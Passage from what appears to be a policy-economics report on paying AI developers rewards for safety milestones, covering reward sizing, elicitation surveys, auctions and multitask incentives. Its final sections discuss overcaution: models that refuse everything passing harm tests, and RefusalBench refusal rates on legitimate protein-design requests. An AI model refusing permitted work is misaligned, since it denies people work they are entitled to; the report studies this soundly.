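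*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) comes closer to estimating the effect of particular safety work. It models a single laboratory over the same 18 months of rapid progress as Gan's racing model. Raising safety's share of computing power from 5 to about 15 per cent, by taking it from customers, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent. If the laboratory does more of the safety work early, with the same loss to customers, the chance falls to 51 per cent, because early findings protect every later model. If the risk starts at 25 per cent, the early schedule lowers it to 14 per cent.

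In these results, a milestone's value, V, is higher if the developer reaches it early and lower for later milestones of the same kind. With constant shares, giving up the first 11.5 per cent of customer services adds 17 percentage points of safety, giving up the next 23 per cent adds another 17, and giving up the next 35 per cent adds 10.

The percentages can't go into a contract. The starting risk is again an assumption, and Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. The model therefore assumes much of what a funder would want to learn from it. It also contains no prices, so the funder would have to put a money value on each percentage point of risk.

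The funder could also ask each member of an expert panel to divide an imaginary budget among a dozen possible milestones. The shares would show how the experts rank the milestones and how much more they value one than another. To turn the shares into money, the funder needs at least one milestone whose value it can estimate separately. If the panel gives a cybersecurity milestone three times as much as the chatbot milestone, and the chatbot milestone is worth $600 million, the cybersecurity one is worth $1.8 billion. Experts tend to rate their own specialism highly, so the panel should include people who have no prospect of working on any of the milestones.

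The discount rate also matters. OMB's base case discounts future benefits at 7 per cent a year, which roughly halves the value of harm avoided ten years from now. Jones discounts well-being at about 1 per cent a year, which reduces that value by only a tenth.

### When no figure is credible

A funder with no credible V can work out how large V would have to be to justify the reward. In the running example, each additional success costs $225 million in payments, or about $293 million once k is included. The chatbot milestone's reward is justified if an error costs at least $9.75 on average, and people who can't agree on an exact cost may well agree that it is at least that much. US regulators use the same method, called break-even analysis, for benefits they can't price.

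This test works poorly for catastrophes. To justify the same $293 million, a milestone would have to cut the chance of losing the whole US population by about one in 12 million. Almost any safety milestone might do that, so the test doesn't help the funder choose between them. For such cases OMB's guidelines suggest cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares the costs of different ways to get the same benefit without putting a dollar value on that benefit. The funder fixes a total budget and buys the milestones that give the most safety per dollar. This shows which milestones to buy first, but not whether the budget is the right size.

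### Choosing the reward when the developer's minimum is unknown

So far the funder has known the developer's minimum reward. Usually it will have only a range. Let F(R) be the chance that a reward of R is enough. If the developer succeeds when it does the work and never succeeds otherwise, the funder should choose R to maximise

F(R)(V − kR).

A higher reward makes the developer more likely to do the work, but leaves less of the value for the public if it does.

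Suppose the minimum is equally likely to be anywhere from $100 million to $500 million. Then F(R) = (R − 100)/400, with amounts in millions. Setting the derivative to zero gives V − 2kR + 100k = 0, so

R = ½(V/k + 100).

The best reward is halfway between the lowest possible minimum and V/k, the ceiling for a developer that can't pass without the work. This formula applies until the reward reaches $500 million, which is enough to persuade any developer. With k = 1.3, the reward reaches that level when V/k is $900 million, or V is $1.17 billion.

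| Value of the milestone | Ceiling (V/k) | Best reward | Chance it is enough | Expected gain at best reward | Expected gain at $500m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300m | $231m | $165m | 16% | $14m | −$350m |
| $600m | $462m | $281m | 45% | $106m | −$50m |
| $900m | $692m | $396m | 74% | $285m | $250m |
| $1.17bn | $900m | $500m | 100% | $520m | $520m |
| $2bn | $1,538m | $500m | 100% | $1,350m | $1,350m |

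When the milestone is worth $600 million, the best offer is one that the developer will probably find too small. An offer large enough to ensure the developer did the work would cost more than the milestone is worth, so a refusal would not mean that the programme had failed.

The turning point rises with the cost of public money. It is $900 million when k is 1, $1.8 billion when k is 2, and $2.7 billion for the foundation whose k is 3. It also depends on whose profits count. OMB leaves pure transfers out of the calculation, so a dollar of profit for a domestic developer would cost the public only the 30 cents lost in raising it. On that basis, the best reward for the $600 million milestone rises to $394 million, and the turning point falls to $770 million. But OMB also tells analysts to focus on the country's own citizens. When a European agency pays an American company, the profit goes to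 people outside the public the agency serves, so the original formula applies.

Progress that would have come anyway has a larger effect. Suppose again that the developer passes with probability 0.6 if it does the work and 0.2 if it doesn't, and that its minimum reward lies between $100 million and $500 million. A reward too small to change its behaviour now costs the funder money one time in five, because the developer sometimes passes without doing the work. A reward is worth offering only if the milestone is worth at least about $760 million, and the full $500 million makes sense only if the milestone is worth more than $1.43 billion.

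### Does doubt justify a high reward?

ZEW's advice to err on the high side is right for a milestone worth $2 billion. Offering $281 million would bring an expected gain of about $740 million, little more than half the expected gain from offering $500 million. For the milestone worth $600 million, following the same advice would turn an expected gain of $106 million into an expected loss of $50 million.

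Greater uncertainty about the developer's minimum can lower the best reward. If the funder knew the minimum was $300 million, it would pay exactly that. If the minimum could be anywhere from $200 million to $400 million, the best reward for the $600 million milestone is $331 million. Widening the range to $100–500 million lowers it to $281 million, because the funder no longer tries to persuade developers with the highest minimums. For the $2 billion milestone, the best reward rises across the same three cases, from $300 million to $400 million and then to $500 million.

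The case for setting the reward high is stronger when the uncertainty is about the milestone's value, because the formula uses the average of V. Suppose the funder thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a milestone is worth $200 million and a 10 per cent chance that it is worth $10 billion. The average is $1.18 billion, just enough to justify the full $500 million, although the funder will most likely have overpaid. A small chance of preventing a catastrophe can therefore determine the size of the reward. Whoever estimates that chance in effect sets the reward, so the funder should publish the estimate and the reasons for it.

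Rehse, Valet and Walter base their advice on the great potential benefits of safe generative AI, but one milestone is only a step towards those benefits. The funder may also have another way to get the same result if the developer turns the reward down. Suppose it could always do so through a rule or a grant at a total cost of $600 million. Refusal would then cost the funder at most $600 million, even for a milestone worth $2 billion, and the best reward would again be $281 million.

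### Work drawn away from other hazards

Too large a reward can do harm even when money is plentiful. Delaney warns that a prize may draw people away from more important work. He offers no data, and the size of the effect will depend on how many of the people it attracts are new to safety work. A prize that brings in engineers from other industries displaces little safety work, but one with a short deadline in a field with few qualified people will mostly move them from one safety problem to another.

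The developer's minimum reward doesn't fully cover this loss, because it includes what the developer gives up but not what the public gives up. Suppose a team that costs $4 million in salaries would otherwise have worked on detecting attempts to build biological weapons, and that this work is worth $20 million to the public but earns the developer nothing. The developer will move the team for $4 million, so the funder should subtract the other $16 million from V.

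For the $600 million milestone with a minimum reward of $100–500 million, displaced work with a net value of $200 million lowers the best reward from $281 million to $204 million. If that net value exceeds $470 million, no reward is worth offering.

Open races are the most exposed to this, because a larger reward attracts more teams. In the last section's example, the five extra teams in a race of ten would together spend $300 million on engineers and chips to raise the chance of success by about one percentage point. Some of those engineers would come from other safety work.

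## Finding out what reward developers need

To choose a reward, the funder needs to know roughly what developers would accept, and developers know this better than anyone else. But a developer that expects its answer to set the reward will exaggerate. The developer in the running example needs a reward of $150 million, and has a 60% chance of passing if it does the work. If it claims to need $200 million and the funder believes it, it earns $30 million more on average for the same work.

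An auditor would struggle to show that the claim is false. Much of the minimum is profit the developer would give up by delaying a product. The rest depends on the developer's own estimate of its chance of passing, which its accounts don't show. So the funder must either ask in a way that makes an honest answer the most profitable one, or rely on something other than the developer's word.

### How choice-matching works

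The ZEW proposal recommends *choice-matching*, a survey method for questions whose answers nobody can check. *Honesty via Choice-Matching* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with a firm that wants honest ratings of a trial product. Each respondent answers a main question and does a second task. The firm pays respondents partly for their own results on that task and partly for the results of others who gave the same answer to the main question.

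In the standard version, the main question is multiple choice, and the second task is to predict what share of the other respondents will choose each option. Let S be the score for the accuracy of a respondent's own prediction, S̄ the average score of the others who chose the same option, and λ a weight between 0 and 1 that the surveyor picks. The respondent receives

λS + (1 − λ)S̄

as long as at least one other respondent has chosen each option. Otherwise it receives nothing. Because a respondent's own answer can't affect this condition, it can ignore the condition when deciding what to say.

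S must come from a *strictly proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives the best average score to someone who reports exactly what they expect. One such rule is the negative sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual shares.

Suppose a survey asks developers whether their minimum reward is below $200 million, between $200 million and $350 million, or higher. A developer with low costs takes this as a sign that others' costs are low too, and expects the answers to split 50/30/20. One with high costs expects 20/30/50. If everyone else is honest, the low-cost developer does best on the first part of the score by predicting 50/30/20. For the second part, it wants to be in the group whose predictions it thinks are most accurate. That is the group that also expects 50/30/20, and the developer has to answer honestly to join it.

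If the developer falsely claimed high costs, part of its score would depend on predictions of 20/30/50. It would expect those predictions to score 0.18 points lower than its actual beliefs (0.3² + 0² + 0.3²). With λ at one half, the lie would lower its expected score by 0.09 points. If the funder pays $1 million a point, that is an expected loss of $90,000.

The proof requires respondents to start with the same beliefs about how answers are likely to be distributed, although the surveyor needn't know those beliefs. Each respondent must also think that any option could be somebody's honest answer. Finally, two respondents must expect the same distribution if and only if they have the same honest answer.

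The last assumption is doubtful for AI developers. Two companies may both need $300 million, one because its engineers are busy and the other because it thinks it will probably fail, and they could have quite different views of their rivals. But Cvitanić and colleagues show that the assumption only needs to hold approximately. Answering honestly is still the best strategy as long as respondents' expectations are closer to those of their own type than to those of other types.

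The second task can be any choice, including a prediction, that respondents of the same type would make alike and respondents of different types would make differently. For example, a researcher who wants to know what people would pay for something too expensive to sell in an experiment can also ask what they would pay for a cheaper product that is actually for sale. The researcher then sometimes bases a respondent's purchase on the amount given by someone else whose answer to the main question was similar.

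### ZEW's offer of computer chips

Rehse, Valet and Walter adapt this last version. The EU would first signal that it intended to commit significant funding and ask interested developers to preregister. Only preregistered developers could win the next reward. The EU would then ask a random subset of them for the minimum reward each would need to reach the milestone first, and the most each would pay for advanced graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models. It would offer each respondent GPUs at the price named by another respondent with a similar minimum reward. Finally, it would use the spread of stated minimums to decide how many developers it could afford to attract. It could repeat the survey for each later milestone.

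The proposal assumes that developers with expensive plans need both larger rewards and more chips. Suppose a developer with a minimum reward of $150 million values a batch of GPUs at $8 million, while one with a minimum of $300 million values it at $12 million. If the first developer claims to need $300 million, the EU will offer it the GPUs for $12 million. It can decline and lose nothing, because an honest answer would have brought an offer at $8 million, which is what the chips are worth to it. The lie costs the developer $4 million only if it has to buy, so the proposal would ideally make the purchase compulsory.

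Even a compulsory purchase doesn't make honesty the best strategy for developers. If the high-cost developer claims to need only $150 million, it gets GPUs worth $12 million for $8 million. The proposal is wrong to treat understating as the mirror image of overstating, because a price that is too low benefits the buyer. A developer also has no reason to be honest about what it would pay for GPUs, since that figure sets only someone else's price.

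A standard procedure from experimental economics would fix both problems. The EU draws a price at random, say between zero and $20 million, and the developer buys at that price if its stated value is at least that high. The EU uses the developer's own stated value half the time and a similar respondent's the other half. A developer that misstates its value risks paying too much or missing a good price. In the example, misstating the minimum reward in either direction costs the developer $200,000 on average. Considering only the GPUs, the developer now does best by answering honestly, but the penalty for overstating has fallen from $4 million to $200,000.

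GPUs may also be the wrong product. Developers can buy or rent them elsewhere, so few would name a figure much above the market price, and the EU would learn little from similar figures about who needs a large reward. A developer's minimum may not reflect its need either, since a university team with a low minimum may badly need chips and a large company with a high one may have plenty. Non-public training data, which the proposal mentions as an alternative, at least has no market price.

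### Few respondents with a lot to gain

Standard choice-matching requires at least two more respondents than answer options. If there were only one more respondent than options, the payment condition could hold only if the other respondents had chosen each option exactly once. Every respondent would then predict equal shares regardless of its own answer, so its prediction would give no information about that answer.

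Few companies build the most advanced models. If six take part, the survey can have at most four options, so each option would cover $100 million of a range from $100 million to $500 million. The payment condition would also usually fail. If each of the other five developers is equally likely to choose any option, the chance that all four options appear is only 23 per cent, and the average reward for honesty shrinks in proportion.

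A more serious problem is that the respondents want the reward to be high. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 such methods and assumes that respondents care about what they earn from the survey but not about what the surveyor does with their answers. Lehmann notes that people who do care how their answers are used behave very differently, and that surveying them requires other methods. The developers in ZEW's survey care a great deal, because they are competing for the reward that their answers will set.

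Suppose five developers truly need rewards of at least $90 million, $120 million, $190 million, $260 million and $375 million. The funder wants to attract three, so it will set the reward at the third-lowest answer. If all answer honestly, the reward is $190 million. By claiming to need $230 million, the third developer raises it by $40 million. If that developer has a 25 per cent chance of winning, the lie is worth $10 million to it, more than the $4 million it might lose on a compulsory purchase of GPUs. With the prediction-based survey, the funder would have to pay more than $111 million a point to outweigh that gain.

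Developers can also overstate safely, because one that names a high figure can still compete. ZEW's question is about being *first*, so the answer also depends on the number of rivals. In the earlier example of a race, a developer needed $150 million alone but $288 million with two rivals. A respondent therefore has to guess how many others will enter, which depends on the reward the survey is supposed to determine. The funder can avoid this by stating the number of competitors in the question.

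#### Collusion

Developers could also agree to raise their answers. If every respondent adds $100 million to its true minimum, each keeps the same neighbours and GPU price. If each has a 25 per cent chance of winning, each gains $25 million on average.

The standard version has the same weakness. Cvitanić and colleagues show that respondents can swap the meanings of the options and earn as much as they would by being honest. Developers have an obvious reason to do this, because labeling a $200 million minimum as $300 million could get them a larger reward. Cvitanić and colleagues find it hard to see why anyone would want to swap meanings, which is reasonable for product ratings.

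Repeating the survey for each milestone would give developers practice at exploiting it. Lehmann describes an experiment in which Gao and colleagues tested a related method, peer prediction, which pays people according to how their reports compare with others'. Over many rounds, participants learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better. People paid a fixed fee were more truthful. The game was unusually simple and therefore easy to exploit, but large companies could also work out how to exploit a more complicated one.

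According to the proposal, respondents might collude or misunderstand the method, but careful design could reduce both problems, and imprecise information is better than none. However, the incentive to overstate pushes all the answers in the same direction. Imprecision alone would do little harm, because the funder could allow for errors in both directions.

### What happened when people used it

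Zawojska and Krawczyk (2026), in *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences*, tried the method on residents of Warsaw. They asked how much extra tax people would pay each year for five years to put solar panels in the city's public spaces. For the second task, participants divided 1,000 złoty (about €220) between themselves and a foundation that plants forests. The researchers carried out the decisions of a few randomly chosen participants.

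One group answered the tax question as in an ordinary survey. The researchers told the other group that they would replace some drawn participants' own division of the money with the average chosen by people who had given similar answers about solar panels. Participants who exaggerated their enthusiasm for the panels might therefore give more to the forest than they wanted to.

The analysis covered 195 people. Those in the ordinary survey offered an average of 198 złoty a year, compared with 300 under choice-matching. The medians were closer, at 100 and 120 złoty. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but it doesn't show which group was more honest, because nobody knows what the panels were worth to the participants.

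Zawojska and Krawczyk argue that the higher figures are plausible, because people often understate their willingness to pay when a survey asks for an amount without explaining how it will be used. Someone who fears a high tax may write zero. But the method depends on participants expecting people who value the panels more to give more to the forest, and the correlation between the two was weak, at 0.19 under choice-matching. When the researchers asked 166 other people what relationship they expected, just over half predicted a positive one and more than a quarter predicted a negative one. Lehmann, who reviewed an earlier version of the study, concludes that it provides no evidence for or against choice-matching.

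The Warsaw participants may have understated their values, whereas a developer gains by overstating the minimum reward it would accept. If choice-matching raised developers' answers too, the funder couldn't tell whether developers were being more honest or exaggerating more.

*A Choice Matching Approach for Discrete Choice Analysis* (Cerroni, Derbyshire and colleagues, 2023) compared choice-matching with an ordinary survey about ready meals. Participants chose between meals that differed in price, salt, fat and the use of antibiotics, then predicted what others would choose. As far as the researchers could judge, choice-matching didn't bring the results closer to people's true preferences, though it may have reduced random variation. A funder worried about exaggeration needs the first improvement.

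#### Do people understand the incentives?

In Warsaw, 81 per cent of those in the ordinary survey said they definitely understood the instructions, compared with 58 per cent under choice-matching. The researchers didn't test whether participants understood them.

People can also respond badly to incentives that are explained in detail. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told students the exact chance that a computer had picked a red urn, then asked them to report it. The payment rule gave students the best chance of an $8 prize if they told the truth. Students who saw figures showing how the rule worked gave false answers more often than those who saw none, and their errors tended towards 50 per cent. When other students chose directly among the gambles the rule offers, most didn't choose the best one.

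Small penalties for misreporting may be part of the explanation. If the true chance was 80 per cent, a student who reported it honestly had an 84 per cent chance of winning the prize, and one who reported 70 per cent still had an 83 per cent chance. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), a later review by the same researchers, finds that the most popular methods of this type discourage honest answers in practice.

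Some researchers just tell people that honesty pays, without explaining the payment rule. Lehmann finds that this improves accuracy slightly but consistently. In an experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people who were asked how much of their earnings they would donate said 77 per cent. Those told that honest answers paid best said 47 per cent, and those who had to give the money donated 44 per cent.

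None of this establishes how AI companies would behave. A company with $100 million at stake can hire an economist to study the rule, so it is less likely than a student to be confused by it, but also unlikely to take the funder's word that honesty is in its interest. Lehmann considers the evidence for the whole class of methods too weak to recommend using them in policy yet.

### A sealed-bid auction

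An auction gives developers a reason not to exaggerate the reward they need, because a developer that bids too high may not be admitted. The funder announces how many developers it will admit, k, and the most it will pay. Each developer submits a sealed bid stating the smallest reward it would accept. The funder admits the k lowest bidders, who are the only ones able to earn the reward, and sets the reward for each of them at the next-lowest bid.

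Suppose the five developers bid their true minimums of $90 million, $120 million, $190 million, $260 million and $375 million, and k is 3. The funder admits the three lowest bidders and sets the reward at $260 million. The developer that needs $190 million gains nothing by bidding $230 million, since the reward is still $260 million. If it bids $270 million, it is no longer among the three lowest bidders and loses a profitable contract. The developer that needs $260 million could get in by bidding $180 million, but the reward would be $190 million, which is less than it needs.

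| Places | Reward | Highest minimum among those admitted | Extra paid to make honesty the best bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 million | $90 million | $30 million |
| 2 | $190 million | $120 million | $70 million |
| 3 | $260 million | $190 million | $70 million |
| 4 | $375 million | $260 million | $115 million |

A maximum reward limits the extra payment. If the funder announces beforehand that it will pay no more than $200 million, the same three developers enter at $200 million instead of $260 million. Developers still do best by bidding honestly, because no bidder can change the maximum. The funder also needs a maximum if it has as many places as bidders, because there is no next bid to set the reward.

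All this assumes that each admitted developer has its own contract. If developers compete for a single reward, the smallest sum a developer would accept depends on which rivals it will face, and it has to bid before it knows who they are.

The auction fails if developers can pass without doing the extra work. A developer with a 20 per cent chance of passing anyway gains from a place at any reward, because it can skip the extra work and might still earn the reward. If all the bidders are in this position, they will bid close to zero, and the funder will learn nothing about how large a reward would get them to do the work.

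The refundable deposit described earlier solves this problem. With a $30 million deposit, the developer in the running example loses money on average by taking a place and doing nothing, unless the reward is above $120 million. This is also the lowest reward for which it would do the work, so it will bid $120 million. Developers with a better chance of passing by luck need a larger deposit, which may exclude small teams.

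Collusion is still possible, because a developer that doesn't get a place sets the reward for those that do. If the $260 million bidder raises its bid to $370 million, the three admitted developers each receive another $110 million if they pass. With a 60 per cent chance of passing, that is worth $66 million on average to each of them, so they could easily pay the losing bidder to raise its bid. With a maximum of $200 million, raising that bid would not increase the reward.

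### Menus and rising offers

If only one developer is suitable, the funder can't hold an auction, but it can offer a menu of contracts and learn the developer's costs from the one it chooses. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole developed the theory of such menus for regulated firms and government suppliers. The funder works out which kinds of developer it might be facing, designs a contract for each, and checks that each kind would prefer the contract designed for it.

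Suppose the work gives a developer an even chance of passing, and that it can't pass otherwise. The funder doesn't know whether the work costs $60 million or $100 million. A single reward that covers both cases has to be $200 million, with an expected payment of $100 million. Instead, the funder could offer these two contracts:

- a reward of $152 million for passing, with no help towards costs;
- a reward of $80 million for passing, plus 60 per cent of audited costs, whether or not the developer passes.

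A high-cost developer would lose $24 million on average under the first contract and break even under the second. A low-cost developer would make $16 million under either, so a slightly larger reward in the first would lead it to choose the first. The funder then expects to pay a low-cost developer about $76 million, which is $24 million less than with the single reward. It still expects to pay a high-cost developer $100 million.

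Covering a larger share of costs would reduce the low-cost developer's profit further, but it would also weaken the developer's reason to keep costs down. The menu also depends on an auditor who can separate spending on the milestone from spending on the next product, which may be hard when the same engineers and chips serve both. Profit lost through delay won't appear on any invoice, so if delay is most of the developer's cost, a menu based on audited spending will do little to reveal it.

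The funder can also start with a low reward and raise it on a fixed schedule until a developer accepts. It publishes the schedule and the maximum, then gives the contract to the first developer that signs. This is easy to explain, and developers don't have to disclose their costs.

But a developer may wait even after the offer exceeds its minimum, which delays the start of the safety work. Suppose the reward has reached $160 million and will be $200 million in two months. Without a deposit, the developer in the running example would earn $36 million on average by accepting now and $60 million by waiting. It will wait unless it thinks a rival has at least a 40 per cent chance of signing first. If it has no rivals, it will wait for the maximum.

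A rising offer, like an auction, is vulnerable to developers that might pass by luck. Without a deposit, one of them may sign early with no intention of doing the work.

### Estimates from people who cannot win

The funder can also hire independent engineers to list and price the work the milestone requires, including any delay, and to estimate how much that work raises the chance of passing. The funder can then use the effort condition to calculate the minimum reward.

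The estimate of the minimum reward will be a wide range. If the work costs between $45 million and $75 million and raises the chance of passing by between 0.3 and 0.5, the minimum reward could be from $90 million to $250 million. A small paid trial can narrow this range. If the trial narrows the cost to between $55 million and $65 million and the increase to between 0.35 and 0.45, the range shrinks to about $122–186 million.

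The funder can also ask the engineers to predict a trial's cost and results, then check the predictions and pay the engineers according to their accuracy. Lehmann advises against methods such as choice-matching when the surveyor can verify the answers, because payment for verified accuracy makes honesty each respondent's best strategy whatever the others do.

For questions that a trial can't answer, the funder could ask people outside the competing companies for predictions. Karger and colleagues tested a method that pays forecasters for matching the predictions of another group. In their trial of 1,284 people, described by Lehmann, this method produced more accurate forecasts than not paying, and about as accurate as paying people for being right. The other group were unusually good forecasters who were themselves paid for accuracy, so a funder would need a comparably skilled group for the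 result to apply. Former employees of AI companies would know more than most outsiders, but the funder should exclude anyone who still owns shares in those companies.

### One developer, a few or many

With only one developer, the funder should start with an independent estimate and make a single offer, using the method for uncertain minimums in the previous section. It must be willing to accept a refusal. If it has a reputation for raising its offers after a refusal, the developer can turn down the first and wait for a better one. A menu is worth the extra trouble if an auditor can see the developer's main costs.

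With between two and about six developers, an auction is usually better, provided that the funder admits fewer developers than bid, requires a deposit and sets a maximum reward based on the milestone's value. The maximum matters most when the bidders need very different amounts. If the cheapest developer needs $90 million and its only rival needs $375 million, the funder would pay the cheaper one $375 million in an auction for one place without a maximum. A rising offer would probably cost less here only if the cheaper developer didn't know how much more its rival needed.

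Choice-matching is more promising with dozens of developers, because each answer then has little effect on the reward. Suppose forty small teams compete for about $10 million, each with a 2.5 per cent chance of winning. An answer that raises the reward by $100,000 is worth only $2,500 to the team that gives it. In the survey with three options, a payment of $30,000 a point would make honesty worth $2,700, slightly more than that gain. The funder could then set a reward for an open race without excluding anyone, which an auction can't do. But a milestone is likely to attract that many competitors only if a university group or small company could afford to attempt it. ZEW's method is therefore least suitable for the large companies whose minimum rewards are the hardest to estimate.

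## Keeping the reward from damaging usefulness and unmeasured safety

Rehse, Valet and Walter point out that the safest generative AI is one that generates nothing. A chatbot that refused every request would pass any test that only counts harmful answers. A company with a product to sell wouldn't go that far, but it might make its model refuse more readily or take engineers off the next version. Either change could bring it closer to the reward while harming something the funder doesn't measure.

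Economists call this a *multitask problem*. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrate it with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing in favour of the basic skills tested. Both can be right, because payment for one task affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, calls such cases "get what you pay for" problems.

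*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) ties the value of a performance measure to two properties, distortion and risk. A measure is distorted if the things that raise the score differ from the things that make the result valuable. It is risky if the score varies for reasons the developer can't control. A count of harmful answers to thousands of questions carries little risk, because the same model will score about the same each time. But it is badly distorted if a model can get a perfect score by refusing everything, and adding more questions of the same kind won't fix that.

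### One developer, two tasks

Suppose a developer divides its effort between safety, a, and usefulness, u. Each unit of safety effort brings it r in expected reward, and each unit of usefulness effort brings it m from customers. The effort costs the developer

½(a² + u²) + γau,

where γ measures how much the two kinds of work compete. When γ is positive, more of one makes the other more expensive, for example because both need the same engineers and chips. The developer earns the most by choosing

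a = (r − γm) / (1 − γ²) and u = (m − γr) / (1 − γ²).

If either formula gives a negative number, the developer does none of that work and chooses how much of the other to do as if it were the only task.

Let γ be 0.5 and m be $10 million. Without a reward, the developer does 10 units of usefulness work and no safety work. An r below $5 million doesn't change this, because the first unit of safety work would add $5 million to the cost of the usefulness work. When r is $8 million, the developer does 4 units of safety work and cuts its usefulness work from 10 units to 8.

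A milestone contract pays a lump sum, so r is the reward multiplied by how much each unit of safety effort raises the chance of passing. If each unit raises it by five percentage points, and the developer can't pass without safety work, an r of $8 million requires a reward of $160 million. A reward of $100 million or less buys no safety work.

The reward also has to rise with the market for capability. To get a units of safety work, the funder needs

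r = (1 − γ²)a + γm.

If customers' demand doubles m to $20 million, the r needed for 4 units of safety work rises from $8 million to $13 million, and the reward from $160 million to $260 million, though the safety work is no harder. A reward that was large enough when the funder announced it can become too small during a boom in demand for AI.

The developer's minimum reward already covers its own lost sales, but not its customers' losses. If each unit of usefulness is worth $3 million more to customers than they pay for it, the fall from 10 units to 8 costs them $6 million. The funder should subtract that $6 million from the expected value of the contract.

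### When safety work makes the product better

Some safety work also helps sell the product, which makes γ negative. With γ at −0.5 and m still at $10 million, the developer does 6.7 units of safety work without any reward. Setting r at $8 million raises this to 17.3 units and raises usefulness work from 13.3 units to 18.7.

A stronger market now reduces the reward needed, so a reward for this kind of work is less necessary, though more effective. Getting 10 units of safety work takes an r of $2.5 million when m is $10 million, and no reward once m reaches $15 million.

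Jensen and colleagues' model of an AI race has a parameter for how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. It can be negative if the market only values safe systems. Their example is the self-driving car, which few people would buy unless it was both safe and capable. Factual accuracy in a chatbot may be similar. Refusing to help with weapons probably isn't like this, and it may annoy customers if the model also refuses harmless chemistry questions.

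### What safety training costs in practice

AI researchers call the loss of usefulness from safety work a *safety tax*. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the fall in a model's reasoning performance between the start and end of safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) calls such a loss inevitable and cites earlier work that found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Measurements show losses, but their size depends heavily on how the developer trains the model.

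*Safety Tax* (2025) reports that models that could already reason well became less accurate at reasoning after further training on examples of safe behaviour. Average reasoning accuracy fell by 7.09 per cent with one set of examples, SafeChain, and by 30.91 per cent with another, DirectRefusal, which did more to restore safety. Two other models lost about 15 points each with DirectRefusal.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) shows how much of the loss developers can avoid. The researchers trained a small reasoning model, s1.1-7B, on three sets of safety examples. They then repeated the training with versions of the examples refined to stay closer to the way the original model answers. With the refined examples, the model was about as safe as before, or safer, and it kept much more of its reasoning ability on two of the sets:

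| Safety examples | Accuracy before training | After ordinary training | After training on refined examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 57.8% | 18.5% | 48.7% |
| R1-ACT | 57.8% | 21.1% | 42.3% |

On the third set, STAR-1, ordinary training reduced accuracy to 40.7 per cent.

With DirectRefusal, the loss therefore shrank from 39 percentage points to 9. A funder who based the reward on the larger loss would overpay any developer that knew the better method. These experiments used small models and added the safety training last, so the percentages may not apply to a leading company's model, but they show that a funder should ask for a recent estimate of the loss, made with the best available method. *SAVeR²* describes another attempt to avoid the loss, in which the model trains on moderately difficult examples and receives several automatically checked rewards.

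#### Needless refusals

A safer model may also refuse legitimate work, which reasoning tests don't measure. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 requests for help with protein design, running each request five times. The requests came in sets of three that asked for the same kind of work on different proteins: a harmless human protein, one from a dangerous pathogen, and one from a toxin or an organism under the strictest controls. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent across the models.

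The models that refused most often weren't necessarily the best at recognising risk. Weidener and colleagues measured this with Youden's J, which here is the share of high-risk requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A model that refuses everything scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but ranked seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 per cent lower than earlier versions without getting better at detecting high-risk requests. J is an imperfect safety measure, because even the high-risk requests described legitimate research, and refusing them wasn't always right.

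Even a low refusal rate can often stop a model from finishing a long task by itself. If a task has ten steps and the model has a 5 per cent chance of refusing each one, it will fail to finish about 40 per cent of the time. A usefulness test made up of single questions would miss most of that loss.

### Safety that the test doesn't cover

The market partly protects usefulness, because a developer loses sales when its model gets worse. It gives much less protection to safety work that benefits people who aren't customers. Holmstrom and Milgrom's discussion of fast-food restaurants illustrates the difference. A franchisee keeps at least 90 per cent of sales, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically has no pay tied to sales or profit. A manager with a large sales bonus could neglect the restaurant's long-term value at the company's expense, but a franchisee would bear that loss.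 Like the franchisee, a developer bears the loss when it makes its model less useful, but the loss falls mostly on others when it neglects a hazard that mainly threatens them.

The two-task model can also describe this. Suppose the funder rewards factual accuracy but not resistance to misuse, and the two compete for the same safety staff, with γ again at 0.5. Each unit of work on misuse resistance is worth only $4 million to the developer, through a better reputation and lower legal risk. To the public, each unit of accuracy work is worth $8 million and each unit of misuse work $6 million. As before, each unit of the rewarded work raises the chance of passing by five percentage points.

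| Reward for accuracy | Accuracy work | Misuse-resistance work | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | $32 million |
| $100 million | 4 | 2 | $38 million |
| $160 million | 8 | 0 | $32 million |

The net benefit is the value to the public plus the developer's gain from misuse resistance, minus the cost of the work. A reward of $160 million produces twice as much accuracy work as a reward of $100 million, but the developer stops working on misuse resistance. Society is then no better off than without a reward, even before counting the cost of raising the money.

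Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best payment for a task when it competes with another task that can't be measured. In this example, their formula sets r at the public value of a unit of accuracy work minus γ times the value of a unit of misuse work, which is $5 million (8 − 0.5 × 6), or a reward of $100 million. Their full formula sets the payment lower still if the agent dislikes risk and the measure is noisy. If a unit of misuse work were worth $12 million or more, r would be $2 million or less, which is too little to induce any accuracy work, so the funder should offer no reward.

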